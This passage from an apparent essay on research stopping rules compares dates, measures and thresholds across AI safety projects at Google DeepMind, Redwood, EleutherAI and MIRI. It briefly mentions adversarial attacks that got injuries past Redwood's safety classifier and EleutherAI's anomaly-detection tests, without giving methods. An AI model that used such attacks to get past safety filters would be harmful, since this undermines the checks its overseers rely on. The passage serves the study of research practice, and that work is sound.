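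Other updates from the same month show the team pursuing new questions raised by its results. Engels and his colleagues reported that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seemed to come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example answers. The next update covered the natural remedy, filtering those examples, and why naive filters fail. Nanda has continued to publish tools for reading activations, so the team changed how it studies model internals but did not stop studying them. These publications don't show how many ideas the team dropped after two weeks, because an idea dropped that early seldom leads to a publication.

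### Dates, measures and thresholds

A complete stopping rule would specify a date, a measurement and a threshold. The other teams' accounts include some of these, but none includes all three.

| Team | Date | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 method | About two weeks, with one extension | Chosen for each project, sometimes at the end | "Good signal" |
| Redwood, injury classifier | None stated | Injuries that get past the filter | None that the team could find |
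| EleutherAI, anomaly detection | None stated | Scores on a model kept aside | None stated |
| MIRI, 2017 directions | A review in the autumn of 2017 | None stated | None stated |

Setting a review date did little to restrain MIRI. When the review came, MIRI had no public standard to measure the work against, and the new directions grew into a large part of its research. EleutherAI had the most useful part, a test it could not have tuned its detectors to pass. If it had also written down that an average score below 0.9 on the second model would end the project, the score of 0.79 would have settled the matter. Redwood's threshold was so strict that the team learned little from missing it. A second, milder threshold, such as making attacks take ten times as long, might have helped. The classifier only doubled the time, so it would still have failed, but the team would have known what the failure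 meant.

A stopping rule set in advance can't protect a team from a faulty test. In Google DeepMind's steering project, reversed labels produced an apparent improvement in recognising made-up answers that would have passed almost any sensible threshold. A team therefore needs a way to overrule its own rule when the test is faulty, but it could also use that freedom to excuse a failure it doesn't like. One safeguard would be to have someone outside the project check the data before anyone sees the scores.
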